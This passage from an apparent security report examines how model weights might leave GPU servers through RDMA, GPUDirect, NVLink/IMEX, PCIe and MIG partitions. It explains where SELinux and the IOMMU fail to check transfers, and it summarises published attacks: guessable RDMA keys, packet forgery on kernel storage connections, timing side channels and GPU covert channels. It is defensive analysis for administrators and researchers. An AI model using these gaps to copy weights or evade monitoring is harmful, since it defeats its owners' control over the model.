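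SELinux does check access when a process receives a descriptor from another process. The kernel calls the file_receive hook, and the code in the Linux kernel's *security/selinux/hooks.c* compares the receiving process's label with the label on the descriptor. If they differ, the receiving process needs the "use" permission for file descriptors. SELinux then normally checks whether the process may read or write the underlying file, but skips this step if the kernel has marked the file's inode (the record that describes the file) as private.

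That exception appears to cover dma-bufs. Hackmann writes in *dma-buf* that each buffer gets its inode from `alloc_anon_inode()`. Linux's "secret memory", which is meant to be harder for other software to read, got its inodes from the same function. Garg, in *[PATCH V3] fs*, explained in 2025 that the kernel had failed to clear the private mark on those inodes, so SELinux skipped its checks.

Garg's fix restored the checks for secret memory. The developers had agreed that SELinux policy should apply to secret memory because programs could hold descriptors for it. Programs can also hold descriptors for dma-bufs, so the same argument seems to apply to them. SELinux already has a special check for passing BPF objects. Feng added it in *selinux* because the normal checks didn't work on the objects' anonymous inodes.

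When one process passes a dma-buf descriptor to another, the "use" permission is probably the only thing SELinux checks. In 2015, another security module was blocking dma-buf sharing, so a developer proposed skipping the whole hook for private inodes, which would have removed this check too. Smalley (2015), in *Re*, objected that this would prevent security modules from checking the descriptor at all.

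SELinux's "use" permission covers every kind of descriptor, so a rule that lets two programs share a log file also lets them share a GPU buffer. If the two programs have the same label, SELinux does not check this permission. An administrator who wants to separate the program that holds the weights from the one that uses the network should therefore give them different labels and deny the permission between them.

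Hackmann's change does help with investigations. All dma-bufs once shared a single inode, so nobody could tell from two descriptors whether they referred to the same buffer. With a separate inode for each, an administrator can see a buffer's identity and size and which processes hold it, but not whether any of them sent it anywhere.

### The 2026 dma-buf object

The Linux kernel's history shows that a dma-buf object for RDMA was merged on 13 February 2026. It lets a program export memory that belongs to the network card, not GPU memory, so that other devices or processes can use it. Srouji (2026), in *RDMA*, gives the examples of memory on the card itself and pages that contain the doorbell registers on NVIDIA's mlx5 cards.

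The kernel can withdraw access to an exported buffer more thoroughly than access to a persistent GPU mapping. According to *RDMA/uverbs* (Hadas, 2026), when the kernel removes the original mapping, it marks the buffer as revoked, notifies every driver that imported it, and then waits for the hardware to finish any operations in progress. It also rejects importers that try to pin the memory, since they might be unable to release it.

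The withdrawal happens when, for example, a driver is unloaded or a program closes its RDMA session. Again, a change in security policy doesn't trigger it. Srouji's change modified only RDMA code, so it added no LSM hook. Passing one of these descriptors to another process should trigger the same "use" check as passing any other dma-buf.

### When the GPU posts the request

With GPUDirect RDMA alone, the GPU's data goes straight to the network card, but a program on the processor still posts the request. The program waits for the GPU to finish a calculation, writes an entry into the send queue and rings the doorbell. For small, frequent messages this wait can take a large share of the total time.

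GPU-initiated networking moves that work to the GPU. NVIDIA's PeerDirect Async, for example, lets a GPU control the network card directly. The program on the processor creates the queue pair as usual and maps the queue and doorbell so that the GPU can write to them. Code on the GPU can then post requests and check for completions. An exported doorbell page might help here because it gives the kernel a standard way to share the doorbell with another device and take it back.

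The kernel's checks on device files and InfiniBand partitions stay the same, whichever processor posts the requests.

A security tool can trace the calls a program makes to the RDMA library on the processor, at least if the program uses the library normally, but the GPU posts requests without making these calls. Pausing the program may not stop the transfers, because code already running on the GPU can continue. To stop them reliably, an administrator would have to kill the process, so that the kernel destroys its queue pairs, or cut off the card.

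### GPUDirect Storage

GPUDirect Storage lets a local drive write file data directly into GPU memory, so a model's weights can reach the GPU without first being copied into main memory.

The kernel keeps more control here than on the RDMA paths. The program has to open the file, so SELinux can check as usual whether trainer_t may access weights_t. The kernel's file system also has to find the data on the drive, so each read normally involves a system call, which the kernel can refuse. But whether SELinux rechecks the file's label depends on how the storage driver issues the read.

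Storage on another machine can remove these checks. Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload*, built a system in which the storage client runs on a DPU, a network card with its own processors. The client is a library that presents stored objects as files. In their tests the data ended up in the DPU's memory, but they also describe how to send it straight to a GPU:

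1. The program registers a GPU buffer, and nvidia-peermem provides the keys.
2. A control channel carries the buffer's address, size and rkey to the storage server.
3. To read an object, the server writes it into the GPU buffer by RDMA. To store one, the DPU or the server takes the data directly from GPU memory.

Decisions about who may have which object belong in the control channel, because it handles authentication and opens files. After that, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a valid rkey and address are enough to access the memory.

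In this design, the kernel on the GPU's machine doesn't open the stored object, so SELinux on that machine has no file to check. A weights_t label would have no effect even if the storage system kept one. An administrator would have to write the equivalent rule in the storage system and rely on that system to identify the client correctly.

AI developers already use storage that bypasses the kernel. Zhu and colleagues cite DeepSeek's 3FS, which reached a combined read speed of 6.6 TiB per second from 180 storage servers over InfiniBand. Its clients read from remote drives by RDMA, though it doesn't explicitly place data in GPU memory.

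### PCIe transfers and the IOMMU

GPUDirect RDMA relies on PCIe peer-to-peer transfers, in which one device reads or writes another device's memory within the same machine. PCIe devices form a tree under the root complex, which connects them to the processor and main memory. The tree may also contain switches, which forward each request according to its address, so a GPU and a network card under the same switch can exchange data without going through the root complex.

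The IOMMU can check these transfers only if they reach it. It sits at the root complex and compares each device's requests with a table the kernel maintains. If the table has no entry for an address, the IOMMU blocks the access and the kernel can log a fault. The kernel can remove an entry while the machine is running. The IOMMU is unusual among the controls on these paths because the kernel sets the rule and hardware applies it to every request.

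Access Control Services (ACS) is a set of PCIe features that can close the gap at the switch. When configured to do so, the switch sends requests between its devices up to the root complex, where the IOMMU can check them. The switch can also verify that the identity in a request belongs to the port it came from, which stops one device from posing as another.

According to NVIDIA, peer-to-peer transfers work best when there are only PCIe switches between the devices. A path through the processor is slower, and some processors severely limit reads between devices. If the path crosses a link between two processors, transfers may be very slow or unreliable. Performance guides therefore often advise administrators to turn off the ACS features that redirect traffic through the processor.

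NVIDIA's guide to GPUDirect RDMA requires administrators to disable the IOMMU or set it to pass-through, so that it doesn't translate addresses, because the software relies on every device using the same physical addresses. The driver also has functions for platforms where devices use different addresses, so the rule may have exceptions.

With the IOMMU off or in pass-through mode, the main limit on what a network card can reach is the card's own table of registered memory. That is enough while the card works correctly, but a faulty or compromised card could read unregistered memory, including kernel memory. Zhu and colleagues list insufficient IOMMU enforcement among the risks of using RDMA in shared clouds.

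Cloud providers have more reason to keep these protections on, because different customers' virtual machines use devices in the same server. A feature called Address Translation Services can reduce the overhead. The device gets an approved translation from the IOMMU in advance, then marks its requests as already translated so that a switch can forward them directly. The provider has to trust the device not to mark a request this way when the IOMMU never approved the address.

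Even a strict IOMMU can't enforce a rule about model weights. It normally distinguishes between devices, not between the programs that share a device, and it has no information about what the memory contains. If trainer_t may use the card and has registered its buffer, the IOMMU will allow the card to read that buffer.

### NVLink between machines

NVLink is NVIDIA's link between GPUs. It originally connected GPUs within one machine, but NVLink switches now extend it across a rack. Code on one GPU can read and write another GPU's memory with ordinary load and store instructions, without a network card, queue pair or rkey.

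NVLink is also much faster than the RDMA network. Zhu and colleagues put its bandwidth at up to 1.8 terabytes per second for each B200 GPU, counting both directions. At half that rate, a 140-gigabyte model would take about 0.16 seconds to leave one GPU, compared with 2.8 seconds over a 400 Gbps network link.

To share GPU memory between machines, a program on machine A creates a handle for a block of memory and sends the handle to a program on machine B, which imports it through CUDA. A background service called IMEX (Internode Memory Exchange) runs on both machines and coordinates the exchange. NVIDIA explains that the service registers with the GPU driver for import events and communicates with other machines over TCP/IP. Once the memory is mapped, the data itself goes over NVLink.

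Applications may not need special code for this. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, says that IMEX works at the driver level, so communication libraries can import and export memory without the application managing it.

An administrator who has blocked sockets and RDMA devices for a confined program may therefore have left another path open. NVLink reaches only machines in the same NVLink domain, usually one rack, so it can't carry weights out of a data centre by itself. But it can carry them to a machine with a different security policy, which might then send them further.

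The IMEX services need an ordinary network connection to set up shared memory between machines. The host firewall can block that connection and prevent the setup, but this would affect every job that relies on the service. The firewall can't filter the data that later crosses NVLink, and the network card's byte counters don't include it.

### Partitions and IMEX channels

NVLink partitions determine which GPUs can reach each other. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* describes the GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. By default, all 72 are in one partition, so any of them could communicate with any other. An administrator can divide the rack into several partitions. This is especially important if customers share the rack, since Jain and colleagues treat another tenant's GPU on the same NVLink fabric as a possible attacker.

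Within a partition, the IMEX configuration sets a narrower boundary. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Models*, an administrator or job launcher must list the IP addresses of the participating machines before CUDA applications start. The IMEX service also supports Kerberos for authenticating its connections.

IMEX channels then separate users on those machines. Each channel is a device file, such as /dev/nvidia-caps-imex-channels/channel1. According to a reply in the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread *cuDeviceGetAttribute shows i can use fabric handle, but actually i cannot*, the exporting and importing processes both need access to the same channel. Without it, CUDA returns a "not permitted" error.

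The driver creates no channels by default, and an administrator has to recreate them after each reboot. NVIDIA's *IMEX Channels* recommends automating their creation, because each user needs the same channel number on every machine running that user's job. The driver can create channel 0 automatically, which is convenient when all the applications belong to one user.

Channel 0 can also undo the separation, because the driver uses the lowest-numbered channel that a user can access. In NVIDIA's example, user1 has channel 1 and user2 has channel 2, but both can also open channel 0. Both users' programs then use channel 0 and are no longer isolated from each other. The administrator can fix this by deleting channel 0 or removing the two users' access to it.

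In NVIDIA's corrected example, users own their channel files. This keeps other users out, but Linux ordinarily lets a file's owner change its permissions, so user1 could let user2 in. If the administrator wants a restriction that users can't loosen, root should own the files and a control group or SELinux should limit who can open them.

SELinux can provide such a boundary because each channel is a file that can have its own label. For example, a policy could let trainer_t open only the channel labelled cluster_imex_t (a made-up name). The administrator should test what the driver does when file permissions allow a lower-numbered channel but SELinux refuses it. According to the forum reply, all of a user's processes can share memory if the user has a valid channel, so the rule wouldn't separate that user's jobs from each other.

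Some operators separate jobs by machine instead. A setup script from AWS creates the default channel but requires each job to have exclusive use of its machines. Kubernetes SIGs' *ComputeDomains* describes a system that, by default, starts a separate set of IMEX services for each group of machines running a workload. Both approaches rely on the job scheduler to assign machines correctly.

Cutting off a transfer that has already started is harder. The channel check happens when a program creates or imports a handle, so changing the file's permissions probably won't remove memory that is already mapped. Ending the exporting process should remove it. An administrator could also restart IMEX, but AWS warns that this disrupts other jobs on the same machines. The administrator might accept that disruption during a suspected theft.

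The table compares the checks on each path. "Device files" means the administrator can use file permissions or SELinux to keep a program from opening the hardware.

| Path | Check during set-up | Check on each transfer | What an administrator can log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUDirect RDMA with nvidia-peermem | Device files; memory ownership; partition on InfiniBand | Card checks the rkey and address | Set-up calls; total window use |
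| GPUDirect RDMA with dma-buf | Device files; "use" permission if a process with a different label receives the descriptor; partition on InfiniBand | Card checks the rkey and address | Set-up calls; which processes hold the buffer |
| GPU-initiated networking | Same as the RDMA connection it uses | Card checks the rkey and address | Set-up calls |
| GPUDirect Storage, local drive | File permissions and SELinux label | Kernel handles the read | File opens and read requests |
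| Remote storage direct to GPU | Storage system's own rules | Card checks the rkey and address | Requests on the control channel |
| PCIe peer-to-peer | Drivers arrange the mapping | IOMMU, if it is active and the traffic reaches it | Blocked accesses |
| NVLink between machines | NVLink partition; IMEX machine list and channel | GPU checks that the address is mapped | Opening of the channel file |

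## What weaknesses in RDMA have researchers demonstrated?

On most of the paths described so far, only the network card checks each transfer, by comparing a few numbers in the request with its own records. Researchers have shown that an attacker can often guess these numbers, and that users who share a card can observe each other's activity or slow each other down.

A program with permission to read a model's weights and use the network card can send the weights to another machine without exploiting any flaw. The attacks below matter when an attacker lacks one of those permissions, for example because the memory belongs to another program or the connection belongs to the kernel.

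### The 2007 threat analysis

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued a threat analysis for RDMA as RFC 5042, *Direct Data Placement Protocol (DDP) / Remote Direct Memory Access Protocol (RDMAP) Security* (Pinkerton and Deleganes, 2007). It covers the two protocols behind iWARP.

Pinkerton and Deleganes divide the attacks into three groups: those that a secure channel between the machines can stop, those from a remote machine with its own connection, and those from another program on the same machine. Encrypting the network does little against a hostile local program, because the program's traffic starts inside the protected machine.

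The document reviews countermeasures for each group, but administrators have to provide the secure channel, and card makers and programmers have to protect the memory and queues. The analysis doesn't govern InfiniBand or RoCE, which a separate body, the InfiniBand Trade Association, specifies.

Kornfeld Simpson and colleagues described further gaps in RDMA storage systems in 2020, but they didn't test them on hardware. The following year, a group at ETH Zurich tested weaknesses in RDMA itself on hardware.

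### Numbers that an attacker can guess

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) examined the design of InfiniBand and RoCE and the network cards that implement it. In a workshop talk, Taranov (2021) summarized the work as four adversary models, ten vulnerabilities, six attacks and eight mitigations. The adversaries include attackers on the network and on the machines it connects.

When a packet arrives, the card first uses checksums to look for damage. It then finds the queue pair identified in the packet, and compares the sender's network address and the packet's sequence number with its records for that connection. For a one-sided request, it also checks the rkey, the memory address and the permissions. A forged packet with the right values passes every check, including the checksums, which anyone can calculate because they involve no secret.

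All of these values cross the network unencrypted, so an attacker who can capture the traffic can read them. Other attackers have to guess them, and *ReDMArk* found that guessing was much easier than their size suggests. In a follow-up, *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), the same group measured this again on 31 cards of five models, three from Mellanox and two from Broadcom.

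| Value | Size | Why it is easier to guess than it should be |
|---|---|---|
| Queue pair number | 24 bits | All five models assigned numbers in order, and each card returned to a fixed low number after a reboot |
| Packet sequence number | 24 bits | The range is small enough to try every value, and some programs always start from the same one |
| rkey | 32 bits | Key generators were weak, and some cards gave the first region registered after each reboot the same key |
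| Memory address | 64 bits | Programs often place buffers next to each other, and some storage software uses a fixed address |

A 24-bit sequence number has about 16.8 million possible values. Taranov and colleagues could send a packet for every value in 1.6 seconds, using a 25 Gbps card. They report that this is eight times the speed of the *ReDMArk* tool, which implies that the older tool needed about 13 seconds. Packets with the wrong number did not disturb the victim's connection.

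This attack is practical because queue pair numbers are predictable. If they were random, an attacker would have to try every sequence number with every queue pair number, which would take about 310 days at the same rate. On the cards tested, the first queue pair number after a reboot was between 16 and 1,536, so a program that always starts at boot is likely to get a number in a narrow range.

An unpredictable rkey would add another 4.3 billion possibilities. But all programs on a card get their keys from one shared generator, according to the list of vulnerabilities that Taranov and Rothenberger published with their code. A program's keys can therefore give clues about the keys of other programs on the card.

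Another weakness is the way programs use protection domains. A server may put all its clients' queue pairs in one domain because this is simpler. The card then lets any client with the right rkey reach any region in that domain, so a client with a legitimate connection only has to guess a key to read another client's data. If each client had a separate domain, the card would refuse the request even if the guess was correct.

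*ReDMArk*'s attacks include forging packets, gaining unauthorised access to memory, forcing connections into an error state and exhausting a card's resources. The forgery attack assumes that the attacker is an administrator on another machine in the network and can therefore build packets by hand. None of the attacks shows that someone without access to the RDMA network could reach the memory of machines on it.

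Attackers can obtain leaked rkeys as well as guess them. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues still listed leaked keys and overly broad memory regions among the main risks of using RDMA in shared clouds. A programmer can make a leaked key less useful by registering only the memory needed for a transfer and removing the registration afterwards.

### Reading memory without a trace

In one of the six attacks, an intruder who already controls a program on the victim's machine uses RDMA to make the rest of the attack harder to detect.

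The vulnerability behind this is implicit on-demand paging, a feature that lets a program register its whole address space at once. Programs normally register only particular buffers. With the feature on, another machine that has the rkey can read anything in the program's memory, including data it loads later. As with any one-sided read, security software on the victim's machine doesn't detect the transfer, and the audit log doesn't record it.

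"Without a trace" describes only the reads. The intrusion may leave evidence, and an administrator who logs set-up calls could notice that a program that does not normally use RDMA has opened the device file.

This kind of registration would expose any weights that a program holds in ordinary memory. It wouldn't normally expose weights held only in a GPU, because a program has to register GPU memory separately.

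### Forging packets on the kernel's connections

The kernel also uses RDMA connections, for example to reach disks in other machines. The NVMe over Fabrics (NVMe-oF) protocol makes such a disk look like a local one. Ordinary users can't send commands to the disk. They ask the kernel to read or write files, and the kernel checks file permissions and SELinux labels before it sends anything to the disk.

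Taranov and colleagues showed that an unprivileged user could get around these checks by injecting packets into the kernel's connection. The user needed a legitimate account on one of the two connected machines and access to the same network card, which Linux grants by default. The injection worked on both InfiniBand and RoCE.

The attack depends on two weaknesses. One is that an RDMA packet includes the number of its destination queue pair but not of its source. InfiniBand's designers left out the source number because a reliable connection has only two ends, and the receiving card already has the other end's number on record.

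That was unsafe on the cards tested because none of them checked, when a program created a connection through verbs, whether another queue pair on the machine could already send to the same remote queue pair. An attacker's queue pair could therefore have the same destination as the kernel's, and the remote card could not tell their packets apart.

With TCP, the kernel prevents this kind of forgery by building the packet headers itself and letting only privileged programs use raw sockets, which would allow them to write their own headers. The attacker forged InfiniBand packets by having the RDMA card build valid ones. People had assumed that nobody could forge these packets, because RDMA cards have no raw sockets for InfiniBand.

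Taranov and colleagues used the injection to overwrite blocks on a remote disk. The attack worked against the Linux kernel's NVMe-oF driver and against the Storage Performance Development Kit (SPDK), a popular alternative that runs outside the kernel. In another attack, they gave a storage client false data without changing the disk's contents.

This is worse for SELinux than an ordinary gap in the data path. Even if SELinux correctly refuses a user's request to change a file, the user could overwrite the blocks that hold it. Linux file systems also usually store SELinux labels on disk, so an attacker might be able to change those too, though Taranov and colleagues did not test this.

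Their results concern forging and corrupting data, not stealing it. The remote card sends its replies to the queue pair it has on record, which belongs to the victim, so the attacker doesn't receive them. The attack also assumes that both users share the card without virtualisation. If each had a virtual card with its own network address, the remote card would have another way to tell them apart.

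A large training job often has its machines to itself, so few other users could attack it. But a confined program on one of those machines may still share a network card with the kernel's storage connection, as in the attack.

SELinux's partition check should help on InfiniBand. An administrator could put storage traffic in its own partition and deny users' programs access to the partition's key. The attacker's queue pair then couldn't join the partition, and the storage server's card would drop its packets. Taranov and colleagues didn't test this defence, and the default SELinux rules don't provide it. On RoCE, SELinux would have to keep the program from opening the card.

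The tool also worked from a third machine if the attacker was that machine's administrator. The receiving card checks the sender's network address, so the attacker had to take over the address of one of the connected machines. An administrator can easily do this on RoCE. On InfiniBand, people generally believed that only the subnet manager could assign addresses. Taranov and colleagues found that a machine's administrator could change its address for several seconds before the subnet manager corrected it, which was long enough to inject packets.

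### Why IPsec did not help

IPsec encrypts and authenticates traffic between machines, and some network cards can apply it to RoCE packets. When Taranov and colleagues set it up between two ConnectX-6 Dx cards and repeated the attack as a local user, the forged packets still got through.

An administrator configures IPsec for a pair of IP addresses, so all RoCE traffic between them gets the same protection, whichever user sends it. The attacker succeeded without the encryption keys because the card encrypted the forged packets in the same way as the kernel's.

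With TCP, an IPsec policy can also use port numbers to tell connections apart. RoCE v2 sends every packet to the same UDP port, and the source port doesn't reliably identify a connection. The queue pair number would be more useful, but IPsec treats the part of the packet that contains it as ordinary data. IPsec therefore lets the receiving machine confirm which machine sent a packet, but not which program.

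Similarly, NVMe-oF's own authentication checks a client's identity when the client connects but doesn't authenticate the requests that follow, so the server has no basis for rejecting a forged one.

IPsec stops a remote administrator from forging packets, because the administrator's machine doesn't have the keys for the victims' connection. It also defeated the older *ReDMArk* tool, which used raw sockets, so anyone who tested IPsec with that tool alone would have wrongly concluded that it solved the problem. InfiniBand networks can't use IPsec this way because InfiniBand doesn't run over IP.

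### Breaking and slowing connections

An attacker who can't read or change data may still be able to interrupt its transfer. Many RDMA programs, including NVMe-oF, set up and close connections through the RDMA connection manager, which is partly a Linux kernel module. To close a connection, one connection manager sends another a request containing two secret 32-bit numbers as proof that the request is genuine.

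Taranov and colleagues found that the kernel module accepted these requests from any queue pair, including one belonging to an ordinary user's program. The secret numbers were also closely related, so anyone who found one could work out others. The researchers' tool could find the numbers within an hour on a machine where the attacker had an account.

When the kernel receives a disconnect request, it notifies the program but doesn't close the connection itself. The programs the researchers examined accepted the notice as genuine and closed the connection. NVMe-oF clients then reconnect automatically, but the disk may be unavailable until they do.

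This attack needs no administrator rights, and IPsec doesn't prevent it. In their first test, however, the researchers captured the secret numbers from the network, and the one-hour search applies to connections on machines that the attacker can log in to. They therefore didn't show that a user anywhere on the network could quickly disconnect any machine without capturing those numbers or being able to log in to the machine.

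A local user could also stop disconnected programs from reconnecting. Network card drivers limit the total number of connections on a machine but not the number per user, so one user could take them all. The Linux RDMA controller described earlier can prevent this. Card vendors pointed Taranov and colleagues to it, and they remarked that few administrators knew it existed.

On RoCE, an attacker with administrator rights could slow down other machines' connections by forging congestion notifications. The receiving card sends these notifications when the network is congested to tell the sender to slow down, and they aren't authenticated. In one test, forged notifications cut a connection's speed from 2,713 megabytes per second to 0.04. Other connections on the same card were unaffected, and IPsec would have blocked the forgeries.

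An attacker may be able to cause congestion without forging anything. LoRDMA, an attack published in 2024, sends short bursts of RDMA traffic that trigger RoCE's congestion controls and slow other connections, while the attacker's average rate stays low.

Attacks of this kind don't give anyone access to model weights, but slowing one connection can still delay a whole training job, because its machines regularly wait for each other.

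### What response times give away

*Pythia* (Tsai, Payer and Zhang, 2019) showed that even a client that follows all the rules could use response times to learn which parts of a server's memory another client had read.

A network card keeps information about connections, memory regions and address translations in a small amount of fast memory. When this memory is full, the card moves some of the information to the server's main memory, and requests that need it take slightly longer because the card has to fetch it again.

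All clients share the card's fast memory. If one client has recently read a page of the server's memory, the card probably still has that page's address translation, so the next read of the page will be faster. An attacker can make the card discard the translation, then later time its own read of the page to infer whether someone else read it in between.

In their laboratory, Tsai and colleagues could complete a measurement in as little as 57 microseconds, with 97% accuracy. Random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, because the victim read the page half the time. They tested four types of card, ran the attack in a public cloud, and adapted it to Apache Crail, a storage system that uses RDMA.

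In *Pythia*, the attacker and the victim were ordinary clients on separate machines. The attacker didn't need to control the server or capture the victim's packets, but did need permission to read the page in question. The attack shows when someone else used the data on that page, but doesn't reveal any data that the attacker couldn't already read.

This probably matters little for a store of model weights, which machines tend to read in full and in a predictable order. It could matter more for a shared store of users' documents or cached prompts, where the reads depend on what someone has asked.

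The server is unlikely to detect the attack. Hardware counters may show extra traffic, but Tsai and colleagues note that it is hard to link this traffic to a particular attack. SELinux doesn't help either, because the attacker has permission for every read it makes.

### Crowding out other users of a card

Cloud providers often use a feature called SR-IOV to divide one physical network card into several virtual ones. Each customer's container gets its own virtual card, with separate queue pairs and address translations. But the virtual cards still share the physical card's caches and processing hardware.

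Kim and colleagues tested this separation on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, using two servers connected by RoCE v2. In one experiment, an attacker created many queue pairs and flooded them with small requests. The victim's bandwidth fell by about 94%, from 26.61 to 1.64 Gbps, even though the attacker used less than 5 Gbps.

Another experiment had three victims, with six, three and one queue pairs. Before the attack, they received 15.9, 7.96 and 2.66 Gbps, almost exactly in proportion to their number of queue pairs. A customer can apparently get a larger share of the card's bandwidth just by creating more queue pairs. During the attack, all three victims lost over 90% of their bandwidth.

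The researchers also tried to fill the card's caches and overload its processing hardware. They report that the attacks that filled queues and caches caused delays up to 1,117 times longer than normal. Overloading the processing hardware produced more than 20,000 RoCE pause messages, so the effects could spread beyond the card.

The attack assumes that the attacker controls one container on the victim's machine and another elsewhere. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work to show that an attacker could get a container onto a chosen machine, but they didn't test this step. They also used desktop processors and a small test network, so the losses in a production cloud could differ.

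The paper's results for a mode called "unreliable connected" are harder to interpret because it describes the mode as letting one queue pair communicate with many others, which is a feature of a different mode, unreliable datagram.

The experiments used only valid requests, and the researchers excluded flaws in the RDMA protocol from the study. The results show that virtual cards don't guarantee each customer a fair share of the hardware, but not that one customer can read another's memory or send data to a forbidden destination.

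Quotas on the queue pairs and memory regions each customer may create seem to help. Wang and colleagues report that such quotas cut the loss in a cache attack from 94.5% to 0.08%. A customer can still overload the card with requests on a single permitted queue pair. Preventing that requires a limit on the rate of requests, which Kim and colleagues proposed but left to later work to implement fully.

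### Which flaws can vendors fix?

Card makers could fix some of these weaknesses in new firmware. Others come from the InfiniBand design that RoCE inherited, and fixing them requires a change to the standard or to the hardware.

| Weakness | Where it comes from | Possible fix | Evidence of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable queue pair numbers | Card | Assign random numbers | None reported; present on all models tested in 2022 |
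| Predictable rkeys | Card | Use a stronger generator for each program | None reported |
| No check for duplicate connections | Card | Refuse a second connection to the same destination | None reported |
| No source queue pair number in packets | InfiniBand design | Add the number to each packet | Requires a new packet format |
| No built-in encryption or authentication | InfiniBand design | Add a secure transport | IPsec on some RoCE cards, with the gap described above |
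| Disconnect requests accepted from any sender | Linux kernel | Accept them only from another connection manager | None reported |
| One user can take all the connections | Linux default settings | Set limits with the RDMA controller | Available, but administrators must turn it on |
| Timing differences and crowding | Shared card hardware | Divide the hardware or limit its use | Quotas reduce crowding in research tests |

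Taranov and colleagues notified Mellanox, Broadcom, Intel and the NVMe working group before publishing, but report no fix from any of them. *ReDMArk* had already described the sequential queue pair numbers in 2021, and all five models tested in the later paper still used them. Those tests don't cover newer cards such as the BlueField-3, so the state of current firmware is unclear. An administrator can check whether a card still assigns queue pair numbers sequentially.

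The Linux connection manager also continued to generate weak secret numbers after researchers first described the problem publicly. Taranov and colleagues released *NeVerMore* in February 2022, and the conference version, published that November, cites the generator's code in Linux 5.18.5.

Checking for duplicate connections would be the quickest way to stop local users from injecting packets, but the card would have to search its existing connections each time a program created a new one, which could slow down set-up. A user could also learn where other users' connections went by seeing which destinations the card refused.

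Taranov and colleagues therefore prefer to add the source queue pair number to each packet, so that the receiving card could distinguish the attacker's packets from the kernel's. This would take four bytes per packet, and both ends would need to support the new format. The researchers also suggest a secure transport such as sRDMA, which Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues had proposed earlier. They say that Bedrock, a set of defences for programmable network hardware, could stop the injection too.

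Storage software can authenticate its own messages without waiting for new network cards. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a code for each message, and the receiver checks the code before acting on the message. This works for NVMe-oF because each read or write includes messages that software handles. It can't protect a purely one-sided RDMA read, because no software on the remote machine is involved.

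Programmers can also make these weaknesses harder to exploit. The Linux NVMe-oF driver registers memory for a single request and then withdraws access, so an attacker has little time to use a guessed rkey. SPDK registers its memory once and keeps the same key, because a program outside the kernel can't change registrations as efficiently. In the tests, SPDK was much easier to attack with forged writes to memory.

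Some sites could keep the storage connection off the host. NVIDIA's BlueField cards can present a remote disk to the host as a local drive and manage the network connection themselves. Local users then don't share an RDMA driver with the storage connection, which Taranov and colleagues say prevents the attacks by local users.

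## Can outsiders read weights from GPU memory or the links around it?

Researchers have rebuilt small models from the traffic between a processor and a GPU, and have read language model weights out of a workstation GPU's memory. Both attacks got around the operating system's access rules. The attackers never asked the kernel for the weights, so SELinux had no request to deny. Neither demonstration used the server GPUs that run the largest models.

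An outsider here is anyone the model's owner hasn't authorised to handle the weights, such as a technician, a cloud operator or another customer on the same hardware.

### Listening to the PCIe link

In *Hermes Attack* (2020), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues considered a company that sells devices containing a private model. The buyer can open the case, and even if the company encrypts the disk and protects the processor, the weights cross the PCIe link to the GPU unencrypted. The researchers placed a protocol analyser, a commercial instrument for examining PCIe traffic, between the processor and the GPU and recorded the packets.

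Turning the packets back into a model took a lot of work because only 1% to 2% of them were useful, many arrived out of order, and NVIDIA doesn't document the commands they carry. The researchers first ran models they knew to learn what each type of layer looks like in the traffic. They could then interpret a recording of an unknown model processing a single image.

They rebuilt three image-recognition models on three consumer GPUs, the newest a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti. Each rebuild took 5 to 17 minutes, and the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on test sets of 10,000 images.

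An analyser only records traffic and sends no requests, so the IOMMU has nothing to block. According to Jain and colleagues, a server normally copies a language model's weights to the GPU once, at start-up, and keeps them there. An analyser that starts recording later would miss them. However, fitting one to an ordinary PCIe slot usually means switching the machine off, and the weights cross the link again when it restarts. If the owner has split a large model across many GPUs, the attacker would need a recording from each GPU's link.

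### Leaks between partitions of a GPU

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a GPU into partitions with their own processing cores and memory, which a cloud provider can rent to different customers. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found that all the partitions share one small store of recent address translations, although NVIDIA had promised in its documentation that each partition would have a separate path through the entire memory system. When a program in one partition fills this store, memory accesses in another become measurably slower.

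The researchers used these delays to build a covert channel, a way for two programs to communicate that the system's designers never intended. It carried about 31,000 bits per second with around 99.8% accuracy, both on an A30 GPU in their laboratory and on an A100 at a commercial cloud provider. The rate fell to about 25,000 bits per second when the victim was also training a model. The sender must already be running in the victim's partition, for example as malicious code hidden in a machine learning library.

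At 31,000 bits per second, sending a 140-gigabyte model through the channel would take more than 13 months. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a hundredth of a second, so the channel could be very useful to an attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights.

Covert channels are also a gap in mandatory access control. An administrator can use SELinux to stop two programs from sharing files or sockets, but the programs could still signal to each other through the GPU, because Linux has no security hook that checks the timing of memory accesses.

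NVIDIA would have to divide the shared store in hardware to close the channel properly. As a stopgap, Zhang and colleagues used a spare partition to watch for unusual activity and disrupt it with noise. This didn't slow other customers' programs, but the provider can't rent out that partition.

Jain and colleagues cite the same paper for a much stronger attack, in which a machine that plays no part in serving the model copies the GPU's memory over idle PCIe capacity. The paper doesn't demonstrate this attack. It describes a tool that copies a GPU's whole memory, but Zhang and colleagues built it by modifying NVIDIA's driver on the GPU's own machine, to study how the GPU organises its memory. Installing a modified driver requires administrator rights on that machine, and anyone with those rights probably has easier ways to get the weights.

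*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a similar gap in newer hardware, NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GH200 has counters that track how often the GPU uses data in main memory, and it moves the most frequently used data into GPU memory. All MIG partitions share these counters, and the researchers used them to send about 8,500 bits per second between partitions, with an error rate of 1.5%. Sending a 140-gigabyte model at that rate would take more than four years.

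They also found side channels, which reveal information without any help from the victim. A program in one partition could identify the language model running in another with roughly 90% accuracy by timing how quickly the system moved data. It could also estimate the length of a prompt, with an average error of 4.6 tokens (words or parts of words). Neither technique recovers weights, but a customer may want to keep its choice of model and the length of its prompts private.

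NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it didn't consider this a security issue, because the leak was coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't require shared NVLink. NVIDIA's argument about coarseness is reasonable if the main concern is weights.

### What NVLink reveals

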